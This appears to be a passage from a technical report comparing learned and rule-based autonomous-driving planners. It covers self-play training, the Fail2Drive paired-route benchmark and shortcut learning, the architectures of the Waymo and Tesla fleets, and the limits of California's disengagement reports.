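The learned planners in the 2024 test had all trained on recorded human driving, so their low scores may be due more to imitation than to learning in general. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) instead trained a single network by trial and error in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. The network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 at a time, and learned from all their experiences. It earned rewards for reaching destinations and staying in lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. The researchers varied the weights of these rewards at random, which made some road users cautious and others reckless. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

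GIGAFLOW takes explicit world structure as input: points along lanes, road edges, stop lines, and the size, position and velocity of nearby road users. Its decision rule has almost no built-in structure, with no candidate paths or search. It scored 93.8 on the nuPlan scenarios where PDM-Closed scored 92.1, without training on nuPlan's maps or recordings. The same network also beat the previous best results on CARLA and on Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings. It had 15 collisions in the 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting, and two to other vehicles running red lights.

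A learned planner given an explicit scene can cope with new maps and unfamiliar drivers at least as well as good rules can. As in the 2017 CARLA study, the training method seems to matter more than whether the planner is learned at all. But the researchers stretched, sheared and mirrored the eight training maps, so the network saw more than eight layouts. Mirroring presumably turned right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so even Singapore may have been partly familiar. They also tested the network on ordinary nuPlan scenarios, which are a weaker test of rare situations than interPlan.

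Other groups have had mixed success with learning by trial and error. *CaRL* (2025) describes a planner that scored 93.1 on Val14 in IDM traffic and 93.9 with replayed traffic, ahead of PDM-Closed in both. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach with open-source software, but the resulting planners performed worse than GIGAFLOW. The researchers changed major parts of the training because they wanted the planners to drive in Tartu, Estonia, so the result doesn't show that GIGAFLOW fails to replicate.

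In July 2026, *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reported the first fully learned planner to lead on both Val14 and interPlan, again trained by self-play without human demonstrations. This removes the clearest evidence that rare scenarios require rules. However, the developers still had to anticipate such scenarios, because the training simulator contained construction zones, groups of crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. Wu and colleagues criticize GIGAFLOW for lacking these situations and name interPlan as a benchmark that includes them. RAD's engineers had used their knowledge of the test to write rules, while TerraZero's used it to design training scenes. The network still had to find the manoeuvres itself, which may help if a real construction site differs from the simulated ones.

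### Two planners and a shared check

Combining planners depends less on foreseeing particular scenes. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines PDM-Closed with an extended version of FlowDrive, a planner trained on recorded driving, without retraining either. At each time step, each planner proposes a path. A shared check rejects any path predicted to cause a collision within two seconds, and a scoring formula chooses between the remaining paths. If neither path passes, the car brakes hard.

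Mosaic scored 54.1 on interPlan, compared with 42.7 for PDM-Closed and 44.1 for FlowDrive under the same check. At accident sites, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive each scored zero alone but 29.8 together. Their strengths differed enough that the combination got past some wrecks that stopped each planner alone, though it still scored far below RAD.

The check and the choice between planners had separate effects on Val14. With both planners but no check, Mosaic caused 40 collisions. Adding the check reduced this to 16, but the check worked about as well with only one planner, with 17 collisions for PDM-Closed and 15 for FlowDrive. Adding the second planner reduced the number of scenarios with a score of zero, from 28 or 23 with one planner to 17 with both. This supports designs like Autoware's planned "safety guardian", because an explicit check on the finished path helped whether rules or a network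 had produced it.

The same experiment recorded how often two planners fail together, which is rarely measured. PDM-Closed's path failed the check in 0.45 percent of time steps and FlowDrive's in 0.37 percent. If these failures were independent, both would fail in about 0.0017 percent of steps. Both failed in 0.12 percent, about 70 times as often. This ratio corresponds to *c* in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument for modular systems, and they defended a value of at most 1 for vehicle detection. The failures may coincide because some scenes are hard for any planner, and because both paths were checked against the same traffic forecast, so an error in it could cause both to fail. Le Large and colleagues attribute four of the 16 remaining collisions to limits of that forecast and to perception noise, which a second planner doesn't protect against.

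### Traffic that follows the same driver model

All these scores depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. PDM-Closed uses the IDM to control its own speed, and so do the other cars in nuPlan's reactive tests. Karnchanachari and colleagues warned that this might give an IDM planner an unfair advantage. That advantage can't explain PDM-Closed's lead in ordinary driving, because it also led when the other cars repeated their recorded movements, scoring 93 on Val14 against 73 for the best learned planner in that comparison.

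The traffic model makes a large difference in difficult scenes. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a network trained on recorded driving, instead of IDM, to control the cars that interact most with the tested car. The other cars replay their recordings. IDM cars stick to the centre of their lane and react only to what is in front of them, while the learned cars can also yield, change lanes or edge around an obstacle. *nuPlan-R* tests the same planners in both kinds of traffic.

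| Planner | Random scenes, IDM traffic | Random scenes, learned traffic | Hard scenes, IDM traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Recorded human drive | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

PDM-Closed stayed ahead of the learned planners in random scenes but fell behind both of them in hard ones. This matters for interPlan, where the traffic follows either the IDM or a more assertive version that reacts to the tested car only once that car has fully entered the lane. RAD's lead over LAD was also measured with that traffic, and a rerun with learned traffic could shrink or reverse it.

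Learned traffic is probably biased too, in favour of planners that imitate human drivers. The recorded human drive scored 17 points higher with it in the hard scenes, although the driving was identical, because the surrounding cars behaved more as they had in the recording. PlanTF and Diffusion-Planner learned from the same kind of recordings and may have gained partly for the same reason. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) adds that some measures reward staying close to the recorded drive, which puts planners that don't imitate at a disadvantage even when they drive well.

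A related weakness of self-play is that the agent trains only among copies of itself, as GIGAFLOW did. GIGAFLOW's developers report an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, but they measured this in their own simulator. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that work among the trained agents but clash with those of people. They address this by adding a small amount of human driving data to the training.

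## Matched routes with and without a change

Val14 and interPlan use different roads and traffic, so comparing a planner's scores on the two doesn't show how much of the drop the rare hazards caused. *Fail2Drive*, released by Gerstenecker and colleagues in April 2026, uses 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator to isolate that effect. The routes in each pair have the same road, starting point, traffic and destination, but one contains a deliberate change. On the changed routes, PlanT 2.0, the learned planner that receives true object positions, lost a larger share of its score than TransFuser++, which has to detect objects with a camera and lidar.

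### How the pairs and the score work

All 200 routes are in Town 13, a CARLA map with residential, industrial and rural areas. They average 219 metres, and each is built around one scenario, so it is usually clear what caused a failure. The 17 classes of scenario fall into four groups:

- **Steering:** the car has to avoid an obstacle with an unfamiliar look, shape or position, such as a car parked at an odd angle.
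- **Braking:** the car has to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar, such as a zebra instead of a pedestrian.
- **Behaviour:** the car needs a response that its training rarely or never included, such as waiting at a fully blocked road.
- **Robustness:** the car should ignore the change, such as a picture of a red light on an advertisement.

The familiar route contains a standard CARLA hazard in some pairs and no hazard in others. For example, a fully blocked road is paired with the same road when empty. Losses on pairs like this one measure whether the car can handle the hazard at all, while the other pairs measure how sensitive it is to a change in a familiar hazard.

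Each system receives CARLA's usual driving score, which shrinks with every infraction, and a success rate, which is the share of routes that the car finishes in time without any infraction. *Fail2Drive* combines them in a harmonic mean,

HM = 2 · DS · SR / (DS + SR),

which stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a car finishes ten routes but hits another vehicle on four of them, and each collision multiplies the score for that route by 0.6. Its driving score is 84, its success rate is 60 percent, and the harmonic mean is 70. If the car had one collision on every route, the driving score would be 60 but the harmonic mean would be 0. A fall "from 100 to 0" therefore means that no run was free of infractions, and the car may still have completed most of the route.

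### True object positions did not narrow the gap

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran each system three times and averaged the results. The table shows the harmonic means for the four learned systems that drove reliably on the familiar routes, and for PDMLite-F2D, a rule-based planner.

| System | Input | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | True objects, map | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |
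| TransFuser++ | Camera, lidar | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
| SimLingo | Camera | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | 15.1% |
| PDMLite-F2D | True scene | 96.3 | 94.6 | 1.7% |

PlanT 2.0 and TransFuser++ are more comparable than most pairs of whole systems. Both learned by imitating the rule-based planner PDM-Lite, and Gerstenecker and colleagues based PlanT 2.0's training set on one used for TransFuser++. PlanT 2.0 also had perfect perception, so it should have had the smaller gap if an explicit object list were enough to make a learned planner robust.

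PlanT 2.0's success rate fell by 27 points and TransFuser++'s by 17. That 10-point difference doesn't prove that object lists widen the gap. With 100 pairs, its 95 percent margin of error is about 11 points, if the pairs are independent and the two systems' losses are unrelated.

Newer end-to-end networks score higher but still lose about as much. The comparison in *AutoAgent0* (2026) includes TFv6, a successor to TransFuser++ that also uses radar, and BridgeDrive, which builds on the same perception design. TFv6 fell from 91.7 on the unchanged routes to 74.8 on the changed ones, and BridgeDrive fell from 93.3 to 78.3, losses of 18 and 16 percent. Both scored at least ten points higher on the changed routes than PlanT 2.0 did with true object positions.

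How much the score drops depends far more on the kind of change to the route than on the system. This table gives the score on the changed routes, with the difference from the familiar routes in brackets.

| Group | PlanT 2.0 | TransFuser++ | SimLingo | HiP-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 86.6 (−6%) | 77.0 (−8%) | 71.1 (−9%) | 70.9 (−6%) |
| Robustness | 82.9 (−14%) | 93.7 (−2%) | 86.8 (−6%) | 82.3 (+4%) |
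| Steering | 36.2 (−44%) | 40.4 (−31%) | 45.9 (−32%) | 40.8 (−27%) |
| Behaviour | 36.7 (−60%) | 47.2 (−44%) | 31.2 (−64%) | 42.6 (−47%) |

PlanT 2.0 scored best only in the braking group. All four systems did badly in the behaviour group, as we would expect if a learned planner needs demonstrations of a manoeuvre whether or not it is given the objects' positions.

### Blocked roads, missing cones and unfamiliar obstacles

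In one behaviour scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the obstacle. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5 percent of its score, the most of the four systems, and TransFuser++ lost 26.7 percent, the least. The training scenes had included only obstacles that a car could get past. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports a similar weakness in its simulator tests, where learned driving systems differed from a scripted expert most in whether they stopped.

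In a more extreme version, a wall stands across the road, usually with a life-size photograph of a road printed on it. All four systems' scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo planned to drive into the photograph and identified a car in it. The photograph can't explain PlanT 2.0's failure, because that system has no camera. Either the wall was missing from its object list, or the planner did not respond to an object of that kind. TransFuser++ failed even though its lidar could measure the distance to the wall.

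The construction sites show that systems can rely on different cues in the same scene. Removing only the cones took PlanT 2.0 from 100 to 0. Removing the large warning sign took TransFuser++ from 33 to 0 and SimLingo, which uses only a camera, from 76 to 56. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that TransFuser++ had learned to react to the sign's shape in the lidar data. These results come from very few routes, because each scenario class has only about six pairs and the construction class covers several alterations.

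Unfamiliar obstacles in the car's lane were hard for every system. HiP-AD, PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo all scored between 11 and 12, and TransFuser++ scored 23. In one example, the obstacle was clearly visible in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the network didn't put a box around it. Many of these objects came from the same source as CARLA's standard ones, so an unusual visual style is unlikely to explain the failures.

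### Where the systems held up

Partly covering stop signs with snow, stickers or other textures made no difference to three of the four systems. It could not affect PlanT 2.0, because that system's input marks the stopping line directly. The fourth system, SimLingo, still recognized the signs but stopped too far from the line, and the share of its runs with a stop-sign violation rose from 6 to 33 percent.

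TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often reacted correctly to animals with a roughly human outline. Compact animals such as pigs and crocodiles were more likely to go unnoticed. HiP-AD was more likely to detect an animal as a pedestrian if its legs were clearly visible. A wrong label can therefore lead to the right action, as long as the system also brakes for objects with that label.

Most systems also ignored harmless changes. PlanT 2.0 was the main exception. It swerved for a construction site beside the road as if the site were in its lane, and also for a single mailbox on the centre line, positioned much like a cone. Its reaction to the mailbox shows that its object list included at least some of the new objects, so missing entries can't explain all its failures.

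### How a planner learns shortcuts from a correct object list

If the training scenes with cones are exactly the ones with a blocked lane, a planner that changes lanes when there are cones has the same training error as one that changes lanes when the lane is blocked. The two planners act differently only when a test separates the cues, for example by removing the cones from a blocked lane. Relying on the cones is a form of causal confusion, also called shortcut learning. An object list can't prevent it when the misleading cue is itself on the list.

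Gerstenecker and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts in PlanT 2.0 by editing the list and watching how the planned path changed. When they moved a construction site into the opposite lane, the planner still steered as if the site were in its way. When they removed the cones, it planned to drive straight into the sign. The closed-loop failures of 2026 confirmed that the planner relied on such shortcuts.

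Rotating the car revealed another shortcut. Even with oncoming traffic, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the car pointed about 10 to 15 degrees out of its lane. PDM-Lite only pulls out when the road is clear, so in the training data a car at that angle always had a clear road ahead. The planner had also memorized PDM-Lite's usual lane change. If the car started too close to an obstacle, the planned path kept nearly the same slope and ran into it.

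One shortcut relied on the separate class for emergency vehicles in PlanT 2.0's list, which engineers added so that the planner could treat these vehicles differently. In CARLA's standard scenarios, only emergency vehicles cross a junction without priority. When an ordinary car did so in *Fail2Drive*, PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions, even though the list gave the car's position and speed. SimLingo, which has no such list, had the same problem.

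*Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (Jaeger, 2023) showed that end-to-end networks also learn shortcuts. When given a target point on the route, they use it to recover from steering errors. But shortcuts are easier to find in PlanT 2.0, because researchers can delete one cone from its input list and leave everything else unchanged. They had to infer TransFuser++'s reliance on the sign by comparing it with another network. This supports the hypothesis that structure makes failures easier to interpret, at least for a planner that receives the scene only as a short list.

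### Rules written for the test, and rules added to a network

PDMLite-F2D's small drop in score, 1.7 percent, is weak evidence that rules generalize. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended PDM-Lite specifically to solve the *Fail2Drive* scenarios, to check that each one could be solved, so the changed routes are in distribution for its rules, as interPlan's scenarios were for RAD. They report no score for PDM-Lite without the extension, which would have shown how well the original rules worked on the changed routes.

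A better test is to add rules to a fixed network and compare the two versions. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, added five hand-written rules to TFv6 without retraining it. The rules use the network's own detections and planned path, along with radar readings that need no object class. Several of them rely on the highest speed from which a car can still stop within a distance *d* when braking at a rate *a*:

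*v* = √(2 · *a* · *d*).

A car that can brake at 4 m/s² may drive at up to 12.6 m/s when it is 20 metres from an obstacle. If the network's command would break a rule, the program replaces it with the closest permitted command.

The rules raised TFv6's score on the changed routes from 74.8 to 80.6 and lowered it on the familiar routes from 91.7 to 89.4. The drop from familiar to changed routes therefore shrank from 18.4 to 9.8 percent, although more than a quarter of that improvement came from the lower familiar score. The share of routes with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3 to 3.0 percent, but more runs timed out. This is fairly direct evidence that explicit structure can prevent failures. The comparison is weaker, however, because the score without the rules came from the public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the version with the rules themselves.

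A braking rule can also make a car fail more routes. In an experiment in *AutoAgent0*, adding a plain safe-distance rule to SparseDriveV2, a camera-based network, lowered its success rate on the changed routes from 52.5 to 45.0 percent. Stopping avoids a collision, but a car that never gets past the obstacle still fails the route. The complete AutoAgent0 system, which can also reverse or steer around an obstacle and checks each new path before using it, reached 85.0 percent.

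In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their system before and after adapting it to *Fail2Drive*, a check that PDMLite-F2D lacks. ROSE-Drive adds programmed skills to an existing network. For example, the skill for passing an obstacle computes a path from the obstacle's measured extent and the free space around it. A small vision-language model suggests which skill to use.

| Success rate on *Fail2Drive* | Network alone | With skills, before adaptation | With skills, after adaptation |
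|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT | 64.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| SimLingo | 67.2% | 80.0% | 92.0% |

AutoMoT, a vision-language-action model, gained 18 of the 25 points before the developers used these routes to revise the skills. SimLingo gained about half of its points before then, and its improvement may partly reflect the lidar that ROSE-Drive added. These figures average familiar and changed routes, so they don't measure the generalization gap, but they suggest that programmed skills can help in scenes their developers did not tune them for. PlanT 2.0 had an explicit representation of the scene but learned by imitation how to respond to it, whereas ROSE-Drive's obstacle skill calculates the response from the scene's geometry.

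### What a correct scene description secures

Giving a driving system true object positions rules out missed and misplaced objects, which can greatly affect its results. When AutoAgent0 received the simulator's true scene instead of its own detections, its success rate across familiar and changed routes rose from 83.4 to 90.3 percent. Its failures fell by about two fifths, but almost one run in ten still failed.

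A test in a new town separates the benefit to the overall score from the effect on the gap. Almost 40 percent of PlanT 2.0's training data came from Town 13, which also contains CARLA's 20 official validation routes, averaging 12.4 kilometres each. Gerstenecker and colleagues trained a second version without that town and compared its results with published scores for TransFuser++, using a normalized driving score that corrects for how penalties accumulate on long routes.

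| Normalized driving score | Town 13 in training | Town 13 left out | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 28.6 | 13.4 | 53% |
| TransFuser++ | 4.94 | 2.12 | 57% |

PlanT 2.0 scored far higher in both conditions, and even when trained without the town, it beat the TransFuser++ trained with it. Both systems lost more than half their score when the town was left out of training. These percentages are rough because TransFuser++ had a low score to begin with and PlanT 2.0's scores varied by about three points between training runs. Leaving out the town also made the training data less varied, so the loss isn't only due to unfamiliar roads.

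A list can also be accurate but incomplete. PlanT 2.0's list omits roadside fences, and on some rural roads the planner repeatedly hit them while making room for oncoming cars. PDM-Lite accounted for the fences and left less room for the other cars. The original version of PlanT 2.0's list also omits stationary pedestrians.

The size of these effects on real roads is uncertain. CARLA has few kinds of obstacle, and PDM-Lite handles each in almost the same way, which makes shortcuts unusually easy to learn. SimLingo also learned from PDM-Lite, according to the comparison in *BLUE*, so some failures the systems share may come from it. Recordings of real traffic presumably contain many blocked lanes without cones and many ways of driving around them. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation and recommend more varied obstacles and demonstrations. They did not retrain PlanT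 2.0 on such data, so their results don't show how much of its gap would remain.

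## Fleets on public roads: their architectures and disengagement reports

Companies now run driving systems over millions of miles of public road, where nobody chooses the obstacles in advance. Waymo's and Tesla's own descriptions of their systems don't support the clean division many people draw between these two best-known fleets, with Waymo as the modular case and Tesla as the end-to-end case. California's disengagement reports, the main public record of problems during testing, leave out most of the driving that would be worth comparing.

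### Waymo passes on both objects and learned features

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now carries passengers in driverless cars. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with three large components. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets camera images. A "world decoder" takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do, and proposes paths for the car. Training adjusts all three components to reduce errors in the final output, so the system is end-to-end in Chen and colleagues' sense.

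Waymo's system also contains explicit world structure. A 2026 Waymo slide labels the encoder's output "Objects, sensor embeddings", where embeddings are vectors of learned features. Information can therefore reach the decoder without passing through the object list. If the encoder had no class for a hay bale, the embeddings could still give the decoder some information about it. This fits Weng and colleagues' finding that their planner did much better with a module's internal features than with its boxes alone.

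Waymo gives three reasons for keeping the objects and road elements: they allow safety checks while the car drives, make large simulations efficient, and provide clear signals for grading and training. It doesn't directly claim that a planner copes better with unfamiliar scenes when it receives objects. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests, as a guess based on an earlier Waymo paper, that the network learns what to record about each object. If so, engineers chose to divide the scene into objects but didn't choose how each object is described.

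Waymo relies on the vision-language model for scenes far outside its driving data. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle ahead with a free lane beside it. The geometry permits driving past, but the model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. The model learned from pretraining that burning cars are dangerous. Pretrained features similarly helped the networks that Mallak and Maalouf tested.

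A separate layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer independent and "non-negotiable". It is roughly equivalent to the "safety guardian" that Autoware plans, but it already runs on a commercial fleet. According to the 2025 description, however, the world decoder also produces signals for validating paths. If the layer relies on those signals, an obstacle that the encoder misses may be missing from both the plan and the check. Waymo's two posts don't report how often the layer intervenes, or how often it fails together with the main system.

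Waymo executives present this design as a safeguard that their rivals lack. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car can't "hit refresh". This is a good argument for some kind of check, but a check doesn't require objects and lanes inside the driving model.

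### Tesla treats the scene description as optional

Tesla's driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), was largely hand-written until 2024, when version 12 replaced thousands of lines of code with a neural network, as Nebot and Berrio Perez recount. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, described the current design in his 2025 talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. One network takes video from seven or eight cameras, along with the route and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration. The cars use no lidar, radar or high-definition maps.

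The same network can also detect objects, traffic lights and road boundaries, map occupied space in 3D, or explain a decision in words. Elluswamy calls these outputs auxiliary and says that only the control actions matter in the end. In this report's terms, Tesla runs an end-to-end system with auxiliary outputs.

He says he abandoned the modular design because the interface between perception and planning loses detail and because nobody can write good rules for every trade-off. If a puddle covers the car's lane and the oncoming lane is empty, a rule-based planner needs one penalty for driving through water and another for entering the oncoming lane, and the right balance between them changes with visibility and speed. A network can learn that balance from people who drove around puddles. But a learned planner in a modular system could learn it too, if the object list it received from perception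 included puddles.

Elluswamy also says that Tesla worked on the modular approach for so long because it was "so much easier to debug". This is useful testimony for the legibility hypothesis, because it comes from the company whose system has the least explicit structure. He argues that auxiliary outputs still help engineers interpret the network and provide some safety guarantees. Those guarantees seem doubtful, because TransFuser++ predicted a correct box around a vehicle and then drove into it.

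Elluswamy relies on data to prepare the system for new conditions. The system must reduce thirty seconds of input, about two billion tokens (the units a network processes), to two numbers, so he warns that it could learn false correlations. To counter this, Tesla searches its customers' driving for rare scenes and trains on them. In one video he shows of the results, the car brakes at about 4 m/s² for a vehicle spinning towards a barrier, before that vehicle bounces back into the lane. In another, the car waits for the last of several chickens to cross. The clips show that the network can respond this way, but Tesla chose them, and nobody outside the company can say how often similar scenes went wrong.

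Tesla still wants the network to represent the world's structure, but lets training determine the form of that representation. Release notes for FSD version 14.3.4, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), list a better vision encoder with stronger "3D geometry understanding".

### Wayve, Mobileye, Nvidia and Zoox

Wayve, a British company, trains one foundation model for the whole driving task. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, contrasts this with hand-engineered systems that depend on high-definition maps. Yet Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI found no details of how it works, but notes that Wayve has also described an "Emergency Reflex" that might use additional sensors.

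Mobileye moved from the other direction, starting with modular design. Shashua made a theoretical case for that design in 2016, and in 2023 he still argued that an end-to-end approach was neither necessary nor sufficient. His alternative was a "compound AI system" with architectural restrictions meant to reduce generalization error, which is close to the first hypothesis. *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson* (2025), a forum post that quotes these statements, reports that by 2025 Mobileye was promoting end-to-end AI as part of that compound system. Because the post is second-hand evidence, it supports only a rough classification of Mobileye's architecture.

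Nvidia mainly supplies other companies. Nebot and Berrio Perez list it as a provider of end-to-end technology, with Mercedes-Benz as a partner, and mention an open-source driving agent it released in early 2026. None of these sources describes the driving software of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

In the table, a dash means that none of these sources settles the point.

| Company | Source of the driving decision | Explicit scene outputs | Sensors and map | Separate safety check | Position |
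|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Three components, trained together | Objects and road elements, passed on with learned features | Cameras, lidar, radar, detailed map | Yes, but its independence is unclear | Hybrid |
| Mobileye | Several components, some end-to-end | – | – | – | Hybrid |
| Wayve | One foundation model | – | Avoids relying on detailed maps | "Safety expert", workings undisclosed | Mostly end-to-end |
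| Nvidia | End-to-end model | – | – | – | Mostly end-to-end |
| Tesla | One network | Auxiliary only | Cameras, no detailed map | None described | Closest to end-to-end |
| Zoox | – | – | – | – | Unknown |

No large fleet whose design is known relies entirely on explicit world structure or does entirely without it. Waymo's system does not force all information through an explicit scene description, and Tesla's network learns to produce scene descriptions as well as to drive.

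Comparing Waymo with Tesla wouldn't isolate the effect of explicit structure either, because their sensors, maps, safety checks, routes and use of human supervision also differ. Wayve argues that its single network adapts more easily to new cities, while Understanding AI judges that Waymo's hybrid seems perfectly capable of adapting too. Neither supports its claim with a measured generalization gap.

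### What California's disengagement reports covered

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) collected the closest thing to a public record of such gaps. From 2014 until the rules changed in 2026, companies that tested autonomous vehicles on the state's roads had to report their disengagements every year. The definition in *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.50* mainly covered cases where a failure of the technology was detected or where safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. Each report gave the miles driven and the location and circumstances of every disengagement. According to The Robot Report, the DMV also published whether the driver or the system had initiated each one, starting with the 2020 reports.

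Companies did not have to report driving on private roads, in other states, in simulation or under a deployment permit, which a company obtains after testing, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The last exemption covered most of Waymo's operations in the state. Waymo completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 alone, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

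Systems below Level 3 on the driving automation scale set by the engineering body SAE International were also exempt. At Level 2, a human must supervise the car the whole time, while from Level 3 the system drives by itself under some conditions. FSD (Supervised) counts as Level 2, so the reports omit the vast majority of Tesla's driving. As a result, they contain less about Tesla's fleet, which is the closest to a pure end-to-end system, than about any other.

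### The last annual figures

Test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025. They had covered 4.5 million the year before, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and more than 9 million the year before that. Changes this large probably have more to do with permits and business plans than with technology.

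Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives figures for three companies, which together make up about half of the latest total. Consumer Watchdog is an advocacy group that campaigns against robotaxi companies' plans, but its numbers come from the DMV.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
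| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Chance can't explain why Zoox drove more miles per disengagement than Waymo. If disengagements were independent events, Zoox's 20 would be consistent with about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement, and Waymo's 174 with about 16,600 to 22,400. But the DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies, and older figures show why.

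Waymo's history is the clearest example of how miles per disengagement can mislead as a measure of progress. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* reports that Waymo's figure rose from 5,600 to 11,000 miles between two early reports. It reached 13,219 in 2019, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*. In 2025 it was 19,234. Between 2019 and 2025, Waymo grew from a limited service near Phoenix to a large driverless business, but the figure rose by only about 45%. The most plausible reason is that the easier driving moved to deployment permits, which the reports don't cover, while testing moved to harder places and newer software.

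Other companies' figures are even harder to interpret as measures of capability. Apple went from one mile per disengagement to about 118 in a year while sharply cutting its test miles, according to Claims Journal (2020). Cruise reported 28,520 miles per disengagement for 2020, well above Waymo's figure five years later, but this doesn't establish that Cruise had the better system. Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which Consumer Watchdog takes as evidence that the company isn't ready for passengers. The fall could also come from testing a new vehicle or harder streets, which would be the kind of distribution shift at issue here, but the annual totals don't show which explanation is right.

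### Sorting disengagements by cause

The causes of disengagements could in principle be more informative than the totals, but the companies' categories are too inconsistent to test whether an object list protects the planner from changes in appearance. If it does, failures under such changes should occur mostly in perception rather than in planning.

One early Waymo report, described in techyes.pages.dev's *Google waymo self driving car disengagement dmv california*, attributed most disengagements to "software glitches". Dozens more fell under "unwanted maneuvers", "perception discrepancies" and "recklessly behaving road user". These last three categories overlap because they describe the car's action, a fault in the system and another road user's behavior, respectively. If a cyclist runs a red light and the car detects the cyclist late and swerves, the company can record the event under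 any of the three. The largest category, "software glitches", could include almost anything. None of the four categories shows what the weather was or whether the scene was new to the system.

Companies also differed in how much they disclosed. Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* found that Delphi listed real causes and that Nissan was very detailed, while others gave less. A count that pools all companies would mostly reflect the reporting habits of those with the most disengagements.

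Reported causes of disengagements are also hard to compare across architectures. Engineers can cite a "perception discrepancy" only if they can look up what perception reported. If a single network steers towards a row of cones, its developers may see only an unwanted maneuver, unless they consult an auxiliary output, which might not explain the decision. A modular fleet would then appear to have more perception failures simply because its engineers can identify them. A table of causes would therefore partly measure how easily engineers can diagnose failures, not just how well each system prevents them.

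Even the split between driver-initiated and system-initiated disengagements can mislead. A disengagement is recorded when a car detects a problem and hands over control early, but if the car misses the problem and keeps driving, one is recorded only if the safety driver notices.

### Two equal systems, ten times apart

Route choice and safety-driver policy alone can produce a large difference in disengagement rates. Suppose two companies have equally capable systems and each drives a million miles in a year. On highways, each system needs a human to prevent a dangerous situation once per 100,000 miles. On city streets, which are harder, each needs help six times as often.

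Company A tests mostly on highways and tells its drivers to take over only when a failure is clear. Company B tests mostly in cities and tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts. Company B's drivers make three unnecessary takeovers for every necessary one.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Highway miles | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| City miles | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Necessary takeovers on highways | 8 | 2 |
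| Necessary takeovers in cities | 12 | 48 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 0 | 150 |
| All takeovers reported | 20 | 200 |
| Miles per disengagement | 50,000 | 5,000 |

Routes account for a factor of 2.5 and driver policy for a factor of 4. The reported difference between Zoox and Waymo is a factor of about 3.2, so modest differences in routes and driver policy would be enough to produce it.

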